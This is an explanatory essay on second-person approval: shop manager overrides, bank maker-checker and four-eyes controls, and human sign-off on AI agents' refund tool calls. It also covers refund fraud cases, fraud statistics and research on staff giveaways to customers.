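# Manager overrides and maker-checker controls as precedents for approving AI agents' refunds

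## How second-person approval works at a till, in a bank and for an AI agent

In second-person approval, one person proposes a transaction and another has to agree before it takes effect. Shops use it for unusual refunds and discounts, and banks use it for payments and loans. Software developers now build the same step into AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that take actions, such as issuing a refund, through software tools. In agent sign-off, a person or another AI system approves such an action before it takes effect.

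Customers at a counter or in a support chat often ask for a concession, meaning anything of value they get outside the normal price, such as a refund, discount, credit or free item. The sums are mostly small, and the customer is waiting for an answer. Employers want a second opinion on larger concessions because the employee who grants one is giving away the employer's money.

In banking, the four-eyes principle is the rule that at least two people must take part in a decision, and "six eyes" means three people. Segregation of duties is the wider idea of dividing a task so that no one person can both start and complete it. The Open Risk Manual's *Four Eyes Principle* requires the second person to be independent of the first and competent to judge the matter. It also distinguishes four eyes from dual control, where two people must be present at once, as when a missile crew must turn two keys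 set too far apart for one person to reach. At a till or in a payments office, the two people usually act one after the other, so the second looks at a request that the first has already found acceptable.

Second-person approval is meant to catch honest mistakes and deter dishonesty. To catch a mistyped account number, the second person has to read it. Deterrence can require less, because a clerk who expects a colleague to check may not steal even if the colleague checks nothing, at least until the clerk finds out. Rubber-stamping, which is approving a request without examining it closely enough to be able to refuse it, therefore immediately stops the control from catching mistakes and weakens deterrence more slowly. Collusion removes the deterrent but still lets the two people correct each other's mistakes.

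### A return without a receipt

Epicor's *Manager Overrides* (2019), a training script for the company's shop software, opens with a customer who has no receipt but remembers paying $86.32. The clerk hands over the money, then asks a colleague where to restock the item and learns that the shop has never sold it.

When a manager's approval is needed, the same request involves more people. In Oracle's *Return Transactions*, a manual for the Xstore till system, the cashier first answers a prompt about whether the customer has the original receipt or a gift receipt. If the answer is no, the transaction is a "blind return". The cashier scans the item, picks a reason from a list and may have to type a comment. Because nothing proves what the customer paid, the till may offer the lowest price for the item, and changing that price requires a manager's ID and password. By then the cashier has seen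 the item and heard the customer's explanation, and can still refuse, although that means an argument with the customer, possibly in front of a queue.

Before the cashier pays out, the till compares the amount with the store's limit for blind returns. If the amount is above the limit, a security prompt blocks the refund until a manager enters an ID and password. This is a manager override, which lets a blocked transaction through once a manager logs in, enters a code or swipes a card. Some stores don't allow overrides above the limit, so the return cannot go ahead.

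How much the manager sees depends on the set-up. In Simphony, another till system from Oracle, the screen shows an "Enter Authorization" box for a manager's employee ID. A manager at the till can look at the item and question the customer, but it is quickest to ask the cashier, who has already made up his mind. Epicor's software also lets the manager approve from another terminal by choosing the till, reviewing the transaction details and pressing a button, but from there the manager can't see the goods or the customer.

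A manager can approve a refund in a few seconds. Refusing means taking over the dispute and contradicting a member of staff in front of a customer, who may not come back. If the approval is wrong, the shop bears the loss and may never find out. This imbalance matters because a shop most needs someone to refuse when the customer has no receipt. Oracle's *Return without Receipt*, a guide to the company's NetSuite tills, says these returns are quicker than returns with proof of purchase and more open to fraud.

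The second person in a manager override need not be a manager. In Epicor's system, any user who has a given permission can override for a user who lacks it, so the approver may be a friend at the next till. Epicor suggests a separate login for overrides, so that a leaked password gives access only to the till functions and the store can change it easily. This is sensible security, but if several people share the login, the record no longer shows which of them approved the override. The arrangement in commercetools' *Implement features using administration parameters* prioritizes accountability by giving each user a personal four-digit PIN.

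### A wire with a maker and a checker

In a payments office, the person who enters a transaction is the maker, and the second person who must approve it before it takes effect is the checker. Kayhan (2024), who works in fraud risk management at Citi, explains the process to the bank's corporate customers in *Why Dual Approval Matters*. An accounts clerk enters a payment, and the bank's platform sends it to a pool of checkers chosen in advance by the company. The money stays in the account until one of them verifies the request on a separate device, such as a phone, and releases it.

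Because releasing a payment requires a separate device and login, a criminal who has stolen the maker's password can enter a payment but cannot release it. Whether the checker catches a scam that has fooled the maker depends on what the checker consults. If a forged email supplied the new bank details, a payment compared with that email will match, whereas calling the supplier on a number already on file would give the checker independent information. Kayhan also expects checkers to catch breaches of internal procedure and typing errors in the account number or amount. She claims that the control deters dishonest staff and offers a chance of discovering them early.

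A checker can refuse more easily than a shop manager, because nobody is standing at the desk and there may be time for a phone call. Refusing still makes the payment late, means a clerk has to enter it again, and perhaps offends a colleague who takes the query as distrust. Volume is the more common problem. Some firms say they lack the staff to check everything. Kayhan replies that they can limit approval to certain types of payment or to amounts above a threshold. To cover holidays and sick days, she recommends having at least three people who can approve each eligible transaction. Both measures are practical but leave gaps. A dishonest maker who knows the threshold knows which amounts nobody will look at, and an impatient one may be able to wait for the most obliging checker.

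Banks divide work in the same way. Some payments must pass through three people, a control known as "six eyes", as did the wires that Citibank mistakenly sent to Revlon's lenders in 2020. For loans, the Basel Committee's *General credit risk management* (2026) describes how banks typically combine individual signatures, joint signatures and committees, depending on the size and nature of the credit. The guidance calls for an audit trail that identifies who contributed to the decision and who made it. Staff who wire out funds should report to managers independent of those who bring in the business and those who approve the credit.

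### A refund proposed by an AI agent

Suppose a shop's AI support agent handles a complaint about a broken kettle, looks up the order and arrives at a refund of $86. The model then outputs a tool call, which names a function and its inputs, in this case the refund function, the order number and the amount. In OpenAI's approach, illustrated with a tool that cancels an order, the model can request the action, but the program pauses until a person approves or rejects it.

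OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to its kit for building agents, describes how approval works. Just before a tool call runs, the software checks the approval rule that the developer attached to that tool. The rule can cover every call or only some. In one OpenAI code sample, an email tool waits for approval only if the subject line contains a certain word. OpenRouter, which sells access to language models, gives the example of letting payments under $100 through without a person. If the rule requires approval and nobody has yet decided, the call does not run. The software records the call, pauses at the end of the turn and returns a list of everything awaiting a decision. The approver accepts or rejects each item, and the run continues from where it stopped.

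The approver may see very little. In Strands Agents, another agent toolkit, the standard prompt described in the *Human in the Loop* documentation consists of the tool's name, a notice that it requires human approval, and the input. For the kettle, that would be a function name, an order number and $86. The approver sees the customer's messages and any photograph of the damage only if the developer has arranged it. A summary written by the agent would help, but it would be the proposer's own case for the refund. In OpenAI's kit, one agent can also hand work to another while the request for approval still comes up at the top level, so the person there may have to rule on an action they never directly asked for.

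An approver can reject an AI agent's refund with a keystroke and without offending a colleague. Finding a reason to reject it takes longer, because the approver must open the order and read the conversation while the customer waits and other requests pile up. The time limit comes from the customer's patience rather than the software. Cloudflare, for example, offers an approval step that can wait for months without keeping the agent running.

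Developers can make approval more or less deliberate. In Strands Agents, they can require the approver to type "confirm" instead of a single letter. They can also switch on a mode in which replying "trust" approves the current call and, according to Strands Agents, stores that decision for the rest of the session. OpenAI's kit has a similar option to approve a tool for the rest of a run. A person who uses it to approve a $20 refund also approves any refunds the tool makes later in that run, much as a shop manager who leaves her card in the till approves later overrides in advance.

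The approver can also be an AI system, as in Project Vend, Anthropic's trial of an AI shopkeeper that worked for a time under an AI manager.

### What banking supervisors ask for

Banks apply the four-eyes principle under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's Core Principles, an international standard whose current version dates from 25 April 2024. Principle 26 requires banks to separate the functions of committing the bank, paying out its funds and accounting for its assets and liabilities. Its detailed criteria list segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures under the "four-eyes principle". Supervisors must also satisfy themselves that control staff have enough expertise and authority to be an effective check on the people who bring in business, so a second signature from someone too junior to refuse it would seem to fall short.

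The standard does not bind any bank directly. According to the Basel Committee's *Consolidated guidelines and sound practices* (2026), the Committee's decisions have no legal force, and each country implements them through its own rules. The Committee's *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998) is still one of two source documents for the corporate governance chapter of that guidance, which the Committee planned to finalise in the second half of 2026.

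Principle 26 pairs prevention with early detection. A preventive control checks a transaction before it takes effect, while a detective control, such as a reconciliation of accounts or a review of till records, comes afterwards. Manager overrides, the checker's release and agent sign-off are all preventive, but a preventive control can become a detective one. When Xstore tills lose their connection, staff can enter returns offline, and somebody must approve or reject each one before the store closes. By then the customer may have left with the money. But a later reviewer with a month of records can notice that one cashier accounts for most of the blind returns, which a manager who approves them one at a time probably cannot.

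### The arithmetic of a second check

Take 1,000 requests that somebody ought to refuse. The first person stops 900 and lets 100 through. If the second person misses 10% of those 100, then 10 bad requests get through in the end. People who expect two checks to be far safer than one usually have this sum in mind: 10% of 10% is 1%. The general rule is

bad requests approved = 1,000 × (share the first person misses) × (share the second person misses among those the first missed).

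The last term equals the second person's ordinary miss rate only if the two people make their mistakes independently. If both look at the same screen, or the second trusts the first, the second might miss 80% of the 100 bad requests the first let through. The second check would then stop 20 bad requests, rather than the 90 it would stop if their mistakes were independent, and 80 would get through.

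This can happen even when the checker isn't careless. Suppose the maker stops 900 of 1,000 bad requests and passes the other 100, and the checker would miss 100 if shown all 1,000. If the checker's misses are independent of the maker's, 10 of them will be among the requests the maker passed. If the two people share blind spots, 80 may be, and the other 20 do no harm because the maker has already stopped those requests. Tested alone, the checker scores 90% in both cases. The control's value depends on the checker's miss rate on requests the maker has already passed.

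A third person, under a six-eyes rule, faces the same difficulty. The table is calculated on the assumption that the third person misses the same share of what reaches them as the second does.

| Share of bad requests each later person misses | Approved after two people | Approved after three people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 80% | 80 | 64 |
| 100% (rubber-stamping) | 100 | 100 |

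A second check can increase the number of bad requests approved. If the first person is less careful because someone else will check, and lets through 130 bad requests instead of 100, a checker who misses 80% of them approves 104. At that miss rate, the second check reduces bad approvals only if the first person lets through fewer than 125.

A shop or bank can learn little from ordinary records about which row of the table it is in, because a wrong approval looks just like a right one. A checker who approves 99% of requests may have an excellent maker or may be rubber-stamping. The shop or bank could tell which by planting some known bad requests among the real ones.

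Several pressures can make a checker miss more bad requests. A heavy workload leaves less time for each one, and approving a request clears the queue faster than querying it. A checker who relies on the same information as the maker, such as the forged email or the agent's own summary, can repeat the maker's mistake. Checkers are also less inclined to look for problems when they and the maker both benefit from approval. The Basel Committee's credit guidance warns of conflicts of interest among staff whose rewards depend on loan volume or short-term profit, and a supervisor with a sales target has a similar conflict. At the till the interest may be personal, since sweethearting, in which staff give customers they know or like unauthorised free or discounted goods or services, is easier when the approver is a friend too. Even a manager with no stake in a refund may feel pressure to approve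 it when the customer and cashier are both standing there hoping she will.

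## Manager overrides on store refunds

A till usually requires a manager's approval because the customer has no receipt, the refund is above the store's limit, or the cashier wants to change the till's suggested price. These triggers make sense against a customer who is lying to the cashier, but they are less useful against a cashier who is lying to the shop, because the cashier enters the details that the till checks. A dishonest cashier who attaches a genuine receipt, stays under the limit and accepts the suggested price may never need that approval.

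When the prompt appears, the manager typically knows the amount, the item and the reason given for the refund. To expose a dishonest cashier, the manager would also need to know whether there is a customer, whether the goods came back and whose card will receive the money. A manager at the counter can check the first two by looking. Checking the third means comparing the card with the one used for the purchase, or with the cashier's own, which a manager may not think to do while a queue waits.

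Broughton (2001), writing for security staff in *Protection Officer News*, wanted shops to collect more information before paying refunds. For a return without a receipt, she would ask for the customer's name, address, phone number, reason and photo identification. Someone from the shop would later phone the customer, in what sounds like a customer service call, to check that they had really bought and returned the item. The call comes too late to stop the refund, but it gives the shop information that did not pass through the cashier. Forms alone do less, presumably because some are filed without being read. Broughton's warning signs of fraud include a customer called "U. Sucker" and an address at "2 Forgery Road".

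### How staff turn refunds into money

In the simplest scheme, an employee takes an item from the shop floor, records it as a return from an invented customer and keeps the refund. Broughton called this the most common method, though she gave no figures. If the refund is in cash, the drawer still balances at the end of the day because the till recorded the refund. The loss appears only at the next stock count, which is one item short because the computer added an item that was never returned, and by then it looks like shoplifting.

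Refunds to a card are easier to trace. In May 2026, police in Miami Gardens, Florida, arrested a 20-year-old employee of BrandsMart, an electronics and appliance retailer. According to Local 10's *BrandsMart employee accused of stealing more than $16K through fraudulent return scheme* (2026), the store's loss prevention officers told police that he had processed returns without any merchandise and sent the money to his own debit card. Motor1 describes a similar accusation at a car parts shop, where the owner told police that an employee scanned goods in the store with no customers present and tapped her phone to receive the refund. Police reportedly linked the refunds to her by the last four digits of her card. A manager approving such a refund from another terminal might have seen only an ordinary item at an ordinary price.

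An employee can also refund a sale that never happened. Police in Grapevine, Texas, accuse a former Chick-fil-A worker of ringing up roughly 800 orders of macaroni and cheese trays and refunding them to his own credit cards. Gioino (2026), reporting for *Fortune*, writes that the restaurant had fired him in October 2025 and that detectives found him behind the counter on footage from the following month. FOX 35 Orlando's *Former Texas Chick-fil-A employee charged in $80K refund scheme* (2026) puts the total at just over $80,000, which is about $100 an order. A limit on each refund would have to be about $100 or lower to catch many of them. A limit on the total refunded to any one card could have caught most of them, whatever their size.

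Other schemes need an accomplice. Security Management's *How to Steal Like a Retail Insider* describes people who use fake or altered receipts to return stolen goods, sometimes with help from the employee who handles the return. Broughton describes a version in which an employee buys something with a staff discount at one branch and a friend returns it without a receipt at another for the full price. The second branch's manager sees a real customer with a real product, and the cashier asking for approval may be honest. The evidence is in the first branch's sales records, so a closer check at the counter won't reveal it. Oracle's practice of offering the lowest price for an item returned without a receipt limits the profit, unless a manager approves a higher price.

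Broughton also suggested moving refunds from cashiers to a separate customer service department, which she thought would practically eliminate refund fraud by a cashier acting alone. Under this segregation of duties, service desk staff meet the customer and handle the goods themselves, whereas a manager who overrides a till often relies on the cashier's account of both. The separation doesn't prevent fraud if the cashier colludes with someone at the service desk.

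### What the fraud statistics measure

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) publishes figures on fraud by staff every two years. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) groups false refunds with false voids, which are cancellations of genuine sales, as "register disbursements". These schemes appear in 62 of its 2,402 cases, or 3%. Their median loss is $14,000, the smallest among ACFE's nine categories of asset theft, and the typical scheme lasted 12 months before detection. In retail the share is 11%, higher than in any other industry that ACFE breaks down by scheme, but that is only about a dozen cases.

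Refund fraud is probably more common than the 3% suggests. ACFE asked each examiner to describe only the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. An examiner who had investigated twenty thefts at tills and one big false-invoice fraud would have reported only the invoice fraud, and 29% of respondents had investigated more than 20 cases in the previous two years. This probably also raises the median loss, since a refund fraud was counted only if it was an examiner's largest case. ACFE also has an interest in how readers see the problem, because it certifies fraud examiners and encourages readers to use the report to sell fraud prevention to management and clients.

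ACFE gives "override of existing internal controls" as the main weakness in 19% of fraud cases, behind a lack of controls (33%) and just ahead of a lack of management review (18%). The 19% covers every kind of fraud, from false invoices to bribery, and "override" there means that somebody got round a control. A manager override at a till is itself a control, so the 19% is not a failure rate for manager overrides.

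According to Security Management magazine, refund fraud was among the four most reported methods of internal theft in the 2023 National Retail Security Survey. The magazine also cites a survey by Jack L. Hayes, a loss prevention consultancy, in which retailers reported catching 44,834 dishonest employees in 2022, 18% more than the year before. That increase could mean that shops were trying harder to catch thieves or that more staff were stealing, and the consultancy benefits if its clients assume that more staff were stealing.

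None of these figures shows how often managers refuse overrides or how often those refusals are right. A refund that a manager turns down never becomes a fraud case, so it cannot appear in ACFE's data, and it is unlikely to reach the police or the newspapers. The cases that become public are almost all failures, so they illustrate how an override can fail but can't be used to estimate how often that happens. A shop could start to find out by recording both declined and approved requests and checking a sample of each.

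### One person with both approvals

An override is supposed to involve two people, but a till that requires a code can only check whether the code is valid. Broughton recommended such a code, known only to managers and supervisors, to stop cashiers from giving their friends unauthorised discounts.

Ars Technica's *Best Buy worker used manager's code to get 99% off MacBooks* (2026), drawing on local television reports, describes an employee in Palm Beach Gardens, Florida, who faces a fraud charge for allegedly using his manager's code to discount nearly 150 items. He made 97 of the purchases for himself and 52 for other people, and the group pawned the goods. Some MacBooks were 99% off. The store lost more than $118,000, or about $800 per transaction. The case involved discounts rather than refunds, but any concession that depends on a manager's code would be open to the same misuse by an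 employee who has the code.

No second person checked these sales, so in the earlier arithmetic the second person's miss rate was 100%. The till would still have recorded a valid approval for each sale under the manager's code. Somebody who trusted that record might have concluded that a manager had considered each discount, or that the manager was the thief.

A later review exposed the scheme. 9to5Mac's *Store worker allegedly gave himself a 99% discount* quotes a report, based on the police affidavit, that the store's manager noticed suspicious sales while going through the stock records in December 2024. The alleged fraud had gone on for months. A manager who saw a MacBook on the screen at 1% of its price would have needed little or no training to refuse the discount.

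Honest staff create the same opening when they share a code to save time. A manager who gives the code to a trusted cashier doesn't have to cross the shop for every return, and customers wait less. Broughton noticed a similar problem with paper refund slips. She wanted a second signature on each slip, preferably from a senior employee or manager, but conceded that staff might forge it out of "laziness, convenience or theft". Forging signatures or sharing codes does damage even when nobody involved means to steal, because once the practice is routine, a dishonest employee's approvals look like everyone else's.

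Changing the code regularly helps if an employee has learned it once, but not if he stands next to the manager every day and can watch her type it. A personal card or PIN helps only as long as the manager doesn't lend it. The till could add some protection by sending the manager a message each time somebody used her code. She would then learn within minutes of an override she hadn't made, unless she got so many messages that she stopped reading them.

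### A manager who approves his own refunds

Sometimes the login is genuine and the person using it is authorized to approve refunds. The US Defense Department's Inspector General uses this problem in a fictional training scenario for auditors, *Customer Refunds and Incomplete Sales Transactions*. The scenario is set in a commissary, a grocery store for service members and their families.

The commissary's rules require a store manager to approve refunds. An auditor watches "Store Manager C" take back canned goods from a service member who says he is about to leave the country. The manager doesn't ask for the travel orders that store policy requires. The auditor then finds in the refund records that, over six months, the manager has processed and approved $3,000 in refunds for himself.

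Each of those refunds had a manager's approval, so a check for manager approval alone would have passed them all. The rule was meant to involve a second person, but as written it required only a manager. A better rule would say that nobody may approve a refund that they entered or will receive. A till can stop people from approving refunds they entered by rejecting an approval from the login that started the transaction. It would still need to catch a manager who has kept their old cashier login. That is a realistic worry in this scenario, where the auditor's suspicions begin with two cashiers recently promoted to manager.

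These managers also still work on the tills at peak times and when cashiers are ill or on holiday, which is probably common in small shops. If only one manager is on duty when a customer wants a refund, the shop may have to either let the manager approve his own transaction or ask the customer to come back the next day. It could also let a manager at another branch approve the refund remotely, or allow self-approved refunds and have someone review all of them the next morning.

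In the scenario, nobody reviewed refunds periodically, so nobody else saw the manager's self-approved refunds. A cash count would have revealed little about the other two managers' thefts. Store Manager A suspends a sale while a customer fetches a chequebook and never resumes it, so the till does not record a sale and the drawer isn't short when the money disappears. The auditor estimates that he could have taken as much as $15,000 in three months. Store Manager B cancels a $100 sale while the customer is out of the shop, then pockets the $100 she pays when she returns.

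ACFE finds a similar gap between managers and lower-level employees across all types of fraud. The median loss was $125,000 for managers and $50,000 for lower-level employees, and managers' frauds lasted 14 months compared with eight. Managers have access to more money, so their larger losses may not be due to self-approval. Their frauds may last longer because fewer people check their work or because they commit different kinds of fraud, and ACFE's figures can't separate these explanations.

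### An approver who takes a bribe

Online shops have no manager at the counter, but someone still has to confirm that the goods came back. In December 2023, Amazon sued a group called REKK in a federal court in Washington state, along with some of REKK's customers and seven former Amazon employees whose job included approving returns. Amazon's *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2023) alleges that customers would order a product, keep it and pay REKK a fee, typically 30% or 35% of the price, to get a fraudulent refund.

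Amazon alleges that REKK obtained fraudulent refunds in four ways. It posed as customers and misled support staff, or sent back empty boxes and cheap substitutes. It also tricked employees into revealing their login details, which it used to process refunds, and bribed employees to record products as returned when they were not. Amazon says the seven employees together approved more than $500,000 of fraudulent returns.

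One of them started working at a warehouse in Chattanooga, Tennessee, in January 2023. According to the complaint, she approved 76 false returns between February and May, for which Amazon refunded over $100,000, and REKK paid her $3,500. That would be about $46 per approval, for refunds averaging more than $1,300. At a 30% fee, REKK would have collected at least $30,000 from its customers on the same orders. A second employee at the warehouse allegedly approved 56 returns worth over $75,000 in a single month. Amazon alleges that he was paid more than $5,000, but only "on information and belief", meaning that it believes this without claiming to know it first-hand.

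These are Amazon's allegations in a civil complaint, not a court's findings. Schmall, who reported on the suit, wrote that REKK did not immediately respond to a request for comment and that its Telegram channel had shut down. Amazon's evidence is stronger for the sale of refunds than for the bribery. An investigator working for Amazon's lawyers bought an iPad for $2,066.99, paid REKK and got a refund, although the iPad arrived anyway. This is good evidence that REKK sold refunds, but it does not bear on the bribes, because the refund followed false shipping data that showed a customer refusing the parcel in Georgia, where it had never been. Amazon's evidence of bribery includes screenshots of messages between REKK and employees.

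If the account is right, the employees knew which returns were false, so better training or a clearer screen would not have helped. If refunds had required a second approver, REKK would have had to bribe two people and trust both to keep quiet, which would have been harder still if it couldn't tell who the second person would be. The 76 approvals allegedly concerned orders that REKK had chosen and products that had never come back, so it seems an employee could record a return without having the product in front of her. Making approval depend on something an employee can't supply from a keyboard, such as the weight of the returned parcel, might be cheaper than adding a second approver.

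### Finding abuse in the till records

A manager sees one refund at a time, and many bad refunds look normal on their own. Exception-based reporting, a detective control, uses software to search till records for unusual patterns and pass them to an investigator, who can compare them with camera footage or stock counts. Participants in the 2023 National Retail Security Survey named it among their top five measures against internal theft, according to Security Management.

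The basic method predates the software. Broughton told shops to track refund totals each month, look into any fluctuations and watch for employees whose shifts coincided with more returns than usual. The auditor in the commissary scenario checks the register records in much the same way and finds that 80% of Store Manager A's suspended sales were never resumed, and that A had processed 90% more of these abandoned sales than the other cashiers. A single suspended sale would not have proved anything, because the customer might have forgotten a chequebook.

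Each pattern can have an innocent explanation, so somebody has to investigate before accusing anyone. The examples in this table follow from the schemes described above and from Broughton's warning signs.

| Pattern in the records | What it may reveal | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many refunds to one card, with no purchases on it | An employee refunding to their own card | A customer who often returns gifts |
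| A manager's code in use while the manager is off duty | A shared or stolen code | The manager stayed late without recording it |
| The same login on the refund and the approval | Self-approval | Only one manager was in the shop |
| Refunds when one person is alone on the sales floor | Fictitious returns | Customers who come just before closing |
| Items recorded as returned but missing from stock | Fictitious returns or a bribed approver | Someone put the item on the wrong shelf |

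The best evidence on what monitoring achieves comes from *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015), a study of 392 restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff. The restaurants belonged to five firms and adopted the software at different times, which allowed a difference-in-differences design. The study took the change in theft and sales at a restaurant after the software arrived and subtracted the change over the same period at restaurants that didn't yet have it. This removes the effect of anything common to all the restaurants, such as a busy holiday season.

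Theft fell and productivity rose. *IT monitoring effective in deterring restaurant fraud*, a press release from Pierce's university, Washington University in St. Louis, puts the increase in revenue at about 7%. The software was Restaurant Guard, made by the till company NCR, which stands to gain from such a result. Pierce and colleagues found that the improvement came mainly from existing staff changing their behavior, and much less from dishonest workers leaving. This fits with deterrence, and it led them to argue that misconduct depends on management policy as well as individual ethics.

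The design is much stronger than a simple comparison of restaurants with and without monitoring, but the firms chose when to install the software. If some of them brought in new managers or stricter rules at the same time, the estimate would include those effects too. The study also didn't compare monitoring with manager approval, so it isn't evidence for replacing one with the other. It does show that some theft remained in restaurants that already had managers on the premises, and that monitoring reduced it.

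ACFE reports a weaker association across industries. The median fraud cost $70,000 and lasted nine months at organisations that actively monitored their data, compared with $150,000 and 16 months at those that did not. Automated monitoring first revealed the fraud in only a few per cent of cases, whereas tips revealed it in 43%, and more than half of those tips came from employees. Some of the benefit may therefore come from staff never attempting fraud or giving it up early. However, larger organisations are far more likely to monitor their data, and the benefit may equally come from something else that organisations with monitoring do well.

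When software flags a suspicious refund, a manager still has to decide what to do about it. *Restaurant Theft* (Gust, 2021) quotes the restaurant researchers' interviews with managers, who varied in how they used the monitoring system. Most said they stepped in when theft was "repeated or substantial". This is a sensible way to use limited time, and it spares an honest waiter an accusation over one odd bill. But an employee who occasionally steals small amounts may face no consequences, even after the software flags the thefts.

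## Sweethearting and customer pressure on staff

Sweethearting is harder to recognise as theft than a refund to an employee's own card, because the customer gets the free or discounted item and the employee may get only thanks, a larger tip or a later favour. A free dessert for a regular might be goodwill that the restaurant encourages or an unauthorised gift to a friend, and an onlooker couldn't tell which.

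*Service Sweethearting* (Brady, Voorhees and Brusco, 2012) was the first study of the practice. The researchers paired data from 171 service employees with data from 610 of those employees' customers to compare what staff admitted giving away with what customers thought of the firm. They relied on employees' self-reports rather than till records or stock counts.

About 67% of respondents said they had taken part in sweethearting in the previous two months. A press release from Michigan State University, where Voorhees taught marketing, describes the respondents as nearly 800 employees and customers. But only employees can give away the firm's goods, so the figure is probably a share of the 171 employees, or about 115 people. The employees worked in restaurants, hotels, car washes, tanning salons and other services. Voorhees said he had expected the behavior in bars and restaurants but not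 so much of it in retail or insurance claims.

The release applies the rate to "the nation's service employees", which goes well beyond the sample. *Study: freebies cost companies big money*, an article in Michigan State's student newspaper, The State News, reports that the researchers worked in the area around Florida State University. Voorhees told the newspaper that college campuses were a natural place for sweethearting because people there have small budgets and temporary jobs. The national rate may therefore be lower, although some employees probably hid conduct that could get them fired. The 67% also counts someone who gave away one coffee in two months the same as someone who did it on every shift. The figure suggests that the practice was common among these workers, but it is little help in estimating what it cost their employers.

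### Why staff give things away

The employee data linked sweethearting to features of the job, social motives and pay. Many employees said they hoped for better tips or for a similar deal at the customer's own workplace. If a barista gives a cinema attendant free coffee and gets free films in return, neither employer's records will show a payment.

Brady and colleagues also found that several measurable traits were associated with less sweethearting. Voorhees suggested that employers ask job applicants about risk-taking, ethics and the need for social acceptance. The need for acceptance could plausibly increase or reduce sweethearting, depending on whether the employee wants the approval of customers or of a manager.

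Voorhees thought that reminding staff of their ethical obligations could greatly reduce sweethearting. That is more plausible if many of them don't think of it as stealing, and he told The State News that a lot of people felt there was "truly no harm done". A nearby restaurant's manager told the paper that his branch didn't have the problem because managers monitored most transactions. He may have been right, but managers have little to notice when a giveaway succeeds. A barista in the same article admitted that he used to do it and said that a lot went on without anyone knowing.

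### Satisfaction scores that reward giveaways

Brady and colleagues found that sweethearting inflated customers' ratings of satisfaction, loyalty and positive word of mouth by as much as 9%. Suppose two waiters would each score 4.0 out of 5 for ordinary service, but one raises his score to 4.36 by giving away desserts. A restaurant that pays a bonus for scores above 4.2 then rewards the waiter who is costing it money. If the supervisor's bonus depends on the branch's average score, she gains too, so she has a reason to approve doubtful concessions and overlook those made without asking her.

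The extra goodwill may be toward the waiter rather than the restaurant. In the study, customers' satisfaction with the employee "fully mediated" the effects: once the analysis accounted for that satisfaction, sweethearting had no separate link with customers' view of the firm. If the restaurant fires the waiter, it may also lose the loyalty gained from the free desserts.

Friendship could explain some of the 9%. Employees give things to people they know, and a friend might rate the waiter highly even after paying full price. An experiment that gave desserts to randomly chosen customers could separate the effect of friendship from the effect of the desserts, which is hard to do with a survey. If friendship accounts for much of the difference, the restaurant gets even less in return for its desserts, and the score is still a poor basis for a bonus.

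A firm could partly correct for this by comparing the scores of customers who received a concession with those of customers who didn't. That would work for discounts that went through a manager override, since the till records them, but it would miss unrecorded giveaways, such as a dessert the waiter never rang up.

### Where the loss figures come from

Estimates of what sweethearting costs the whole economy have much weaker support than the survey of 171 employees and their customers. In a press release, Michigan State University put employee theft in the United States at about $200 billion a year and attributed 40% of it to sweethearting, which would be $80 billion. It credited these numbers to unnamed "previous research", so they did not come from the survey.

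*The Imitation Game* (Ertz, Oesterle and Büttgen, 2016), a conference paper from Germany, put losses in the US "retail service sector" at about $400 billion. It cites Brady and colleagues and a 2008 article by Tarnowski in the trade magazine *Progressive Grocer*. *The Service Conspiracy Uncovered*, a University of Hohenheim web page about the same research project, repeats the $400 billion as an annual loss. That is five times the amount implied by the American press release and twice the release's total for all employee theft.

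The percentages don't match either. The German paper puts sweethearting at 35% of revenue losses, while the American release puts it at 40% of employee theft, which is a different total. Both figures trace back to older claims, one in a magazine for grocers and the other in research that the release doesn't identify. A reliable estimate would be hard to produce anyway, because a cashier who deliberately fails to scan an item leaves the same gap in the stock as a shoplifter.

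### Supervisors who do favours for their staff

Supervisors can also give away the firm's property. Ertz, Becker and colleagues (2021), in *An imitation game*, studied "supportive-disloyal" leaders, who help their staff at the company's expense, and examined whether the staff then do the same for customers. For example, a waiter whose manager lets him take food home without paying might give free food to customers.

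A generous supervisor could make staff either more or less likely to give things away. People tend to imitate those who have power over them and reward them, so staff may copy the supervisor's generosity when they deal with customers. But people also want a certain number of good relationships and can substitute one for another, so a waiter who already feels that he belongs at the restaurant may have less need to win over customers with free food.

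Ertz and colleagues found both effects using a survey and an experiment. The 2016 conference paper gives standardised coefficients from a survey of 225 employees who regularly dealt with customers. These measure how many standard deviations one variable moves when another rises by one standard deviation.

| Link | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Supervisor's favours to staff → employee's giveaways to customers (direct) | 0.17 |
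| Supervisor's favours to staff → quality of the relationship | 0.34 |
| Quality of the relationship → employee's giveaways to customers | −0.16 |

Multiplying the last two figures gives the effect that runs through the relationship, 0.34 × −0.16, or about −0.05. Adding the direct effect of 0.17 gives a total of 0.12. Overall, employees whose supervisors did them favours gave more away to customers, but the link was weak.

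A survey taken at one time can't establish that the employees were copying their supervisors. An employer that tolerates theft might have both generous supervisors and generous waiters, and employees who give things away might exaggerate their supervisor's favours to excuse themselves. In the experiment, according to the University of Hohenheim, the researchers described a restaurant with a fictional supervisor and varied how well the employee got on with the supervisor and whether the supervisor did favours. Because the researchers set these conditions, a lax employer can't explain the results. However, people may behave differently with a friend at a real till than when they imagine working for a fictional supervisor.

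These studies looked at what supervisors gave their staff, not at which customer discounts they approved. Still, a supervisor who has let a waiter take food home is in an awkward position when he asks her to approve a free meal for his cousin. If she refuses, he can remind her of the food she let him take, or tell her manager about it. The researchers advise supervisors to build good relationships with staff without using favours.

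### Customers who return worn clothes

In sweethearting, the employee willingly colludes with the customer. Otherwise, a customer who wants a refund against the rules usually has to persuade the employee or wear them down. Harris (2008), in *Fraudulent Return Proclivity*, defines fraudulent returning as taking goods back while knowing that the return breaks the firm's rules or the law. This includes returning working goods that the customer has used or damaged.

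"Deshopping" usually starts earlier, when a customer buys something intending to use it and return it, such as a suit for a job interview. For *The Management of Deshopping and Its Effects on Service*, King, Dennis and McHendry (2007) interviewed nine women at the London flagship store of a womenswear chain. Four were managers or supervisors and five were sales assistants, all with more than a year at the company. The chain had recently introduced a stricter returns policy that offered a refund within 28 days if the customer had a receipt and the item was unworn and undamaged. At the same time, it introduced a customer service policy meant to keep customers happy.

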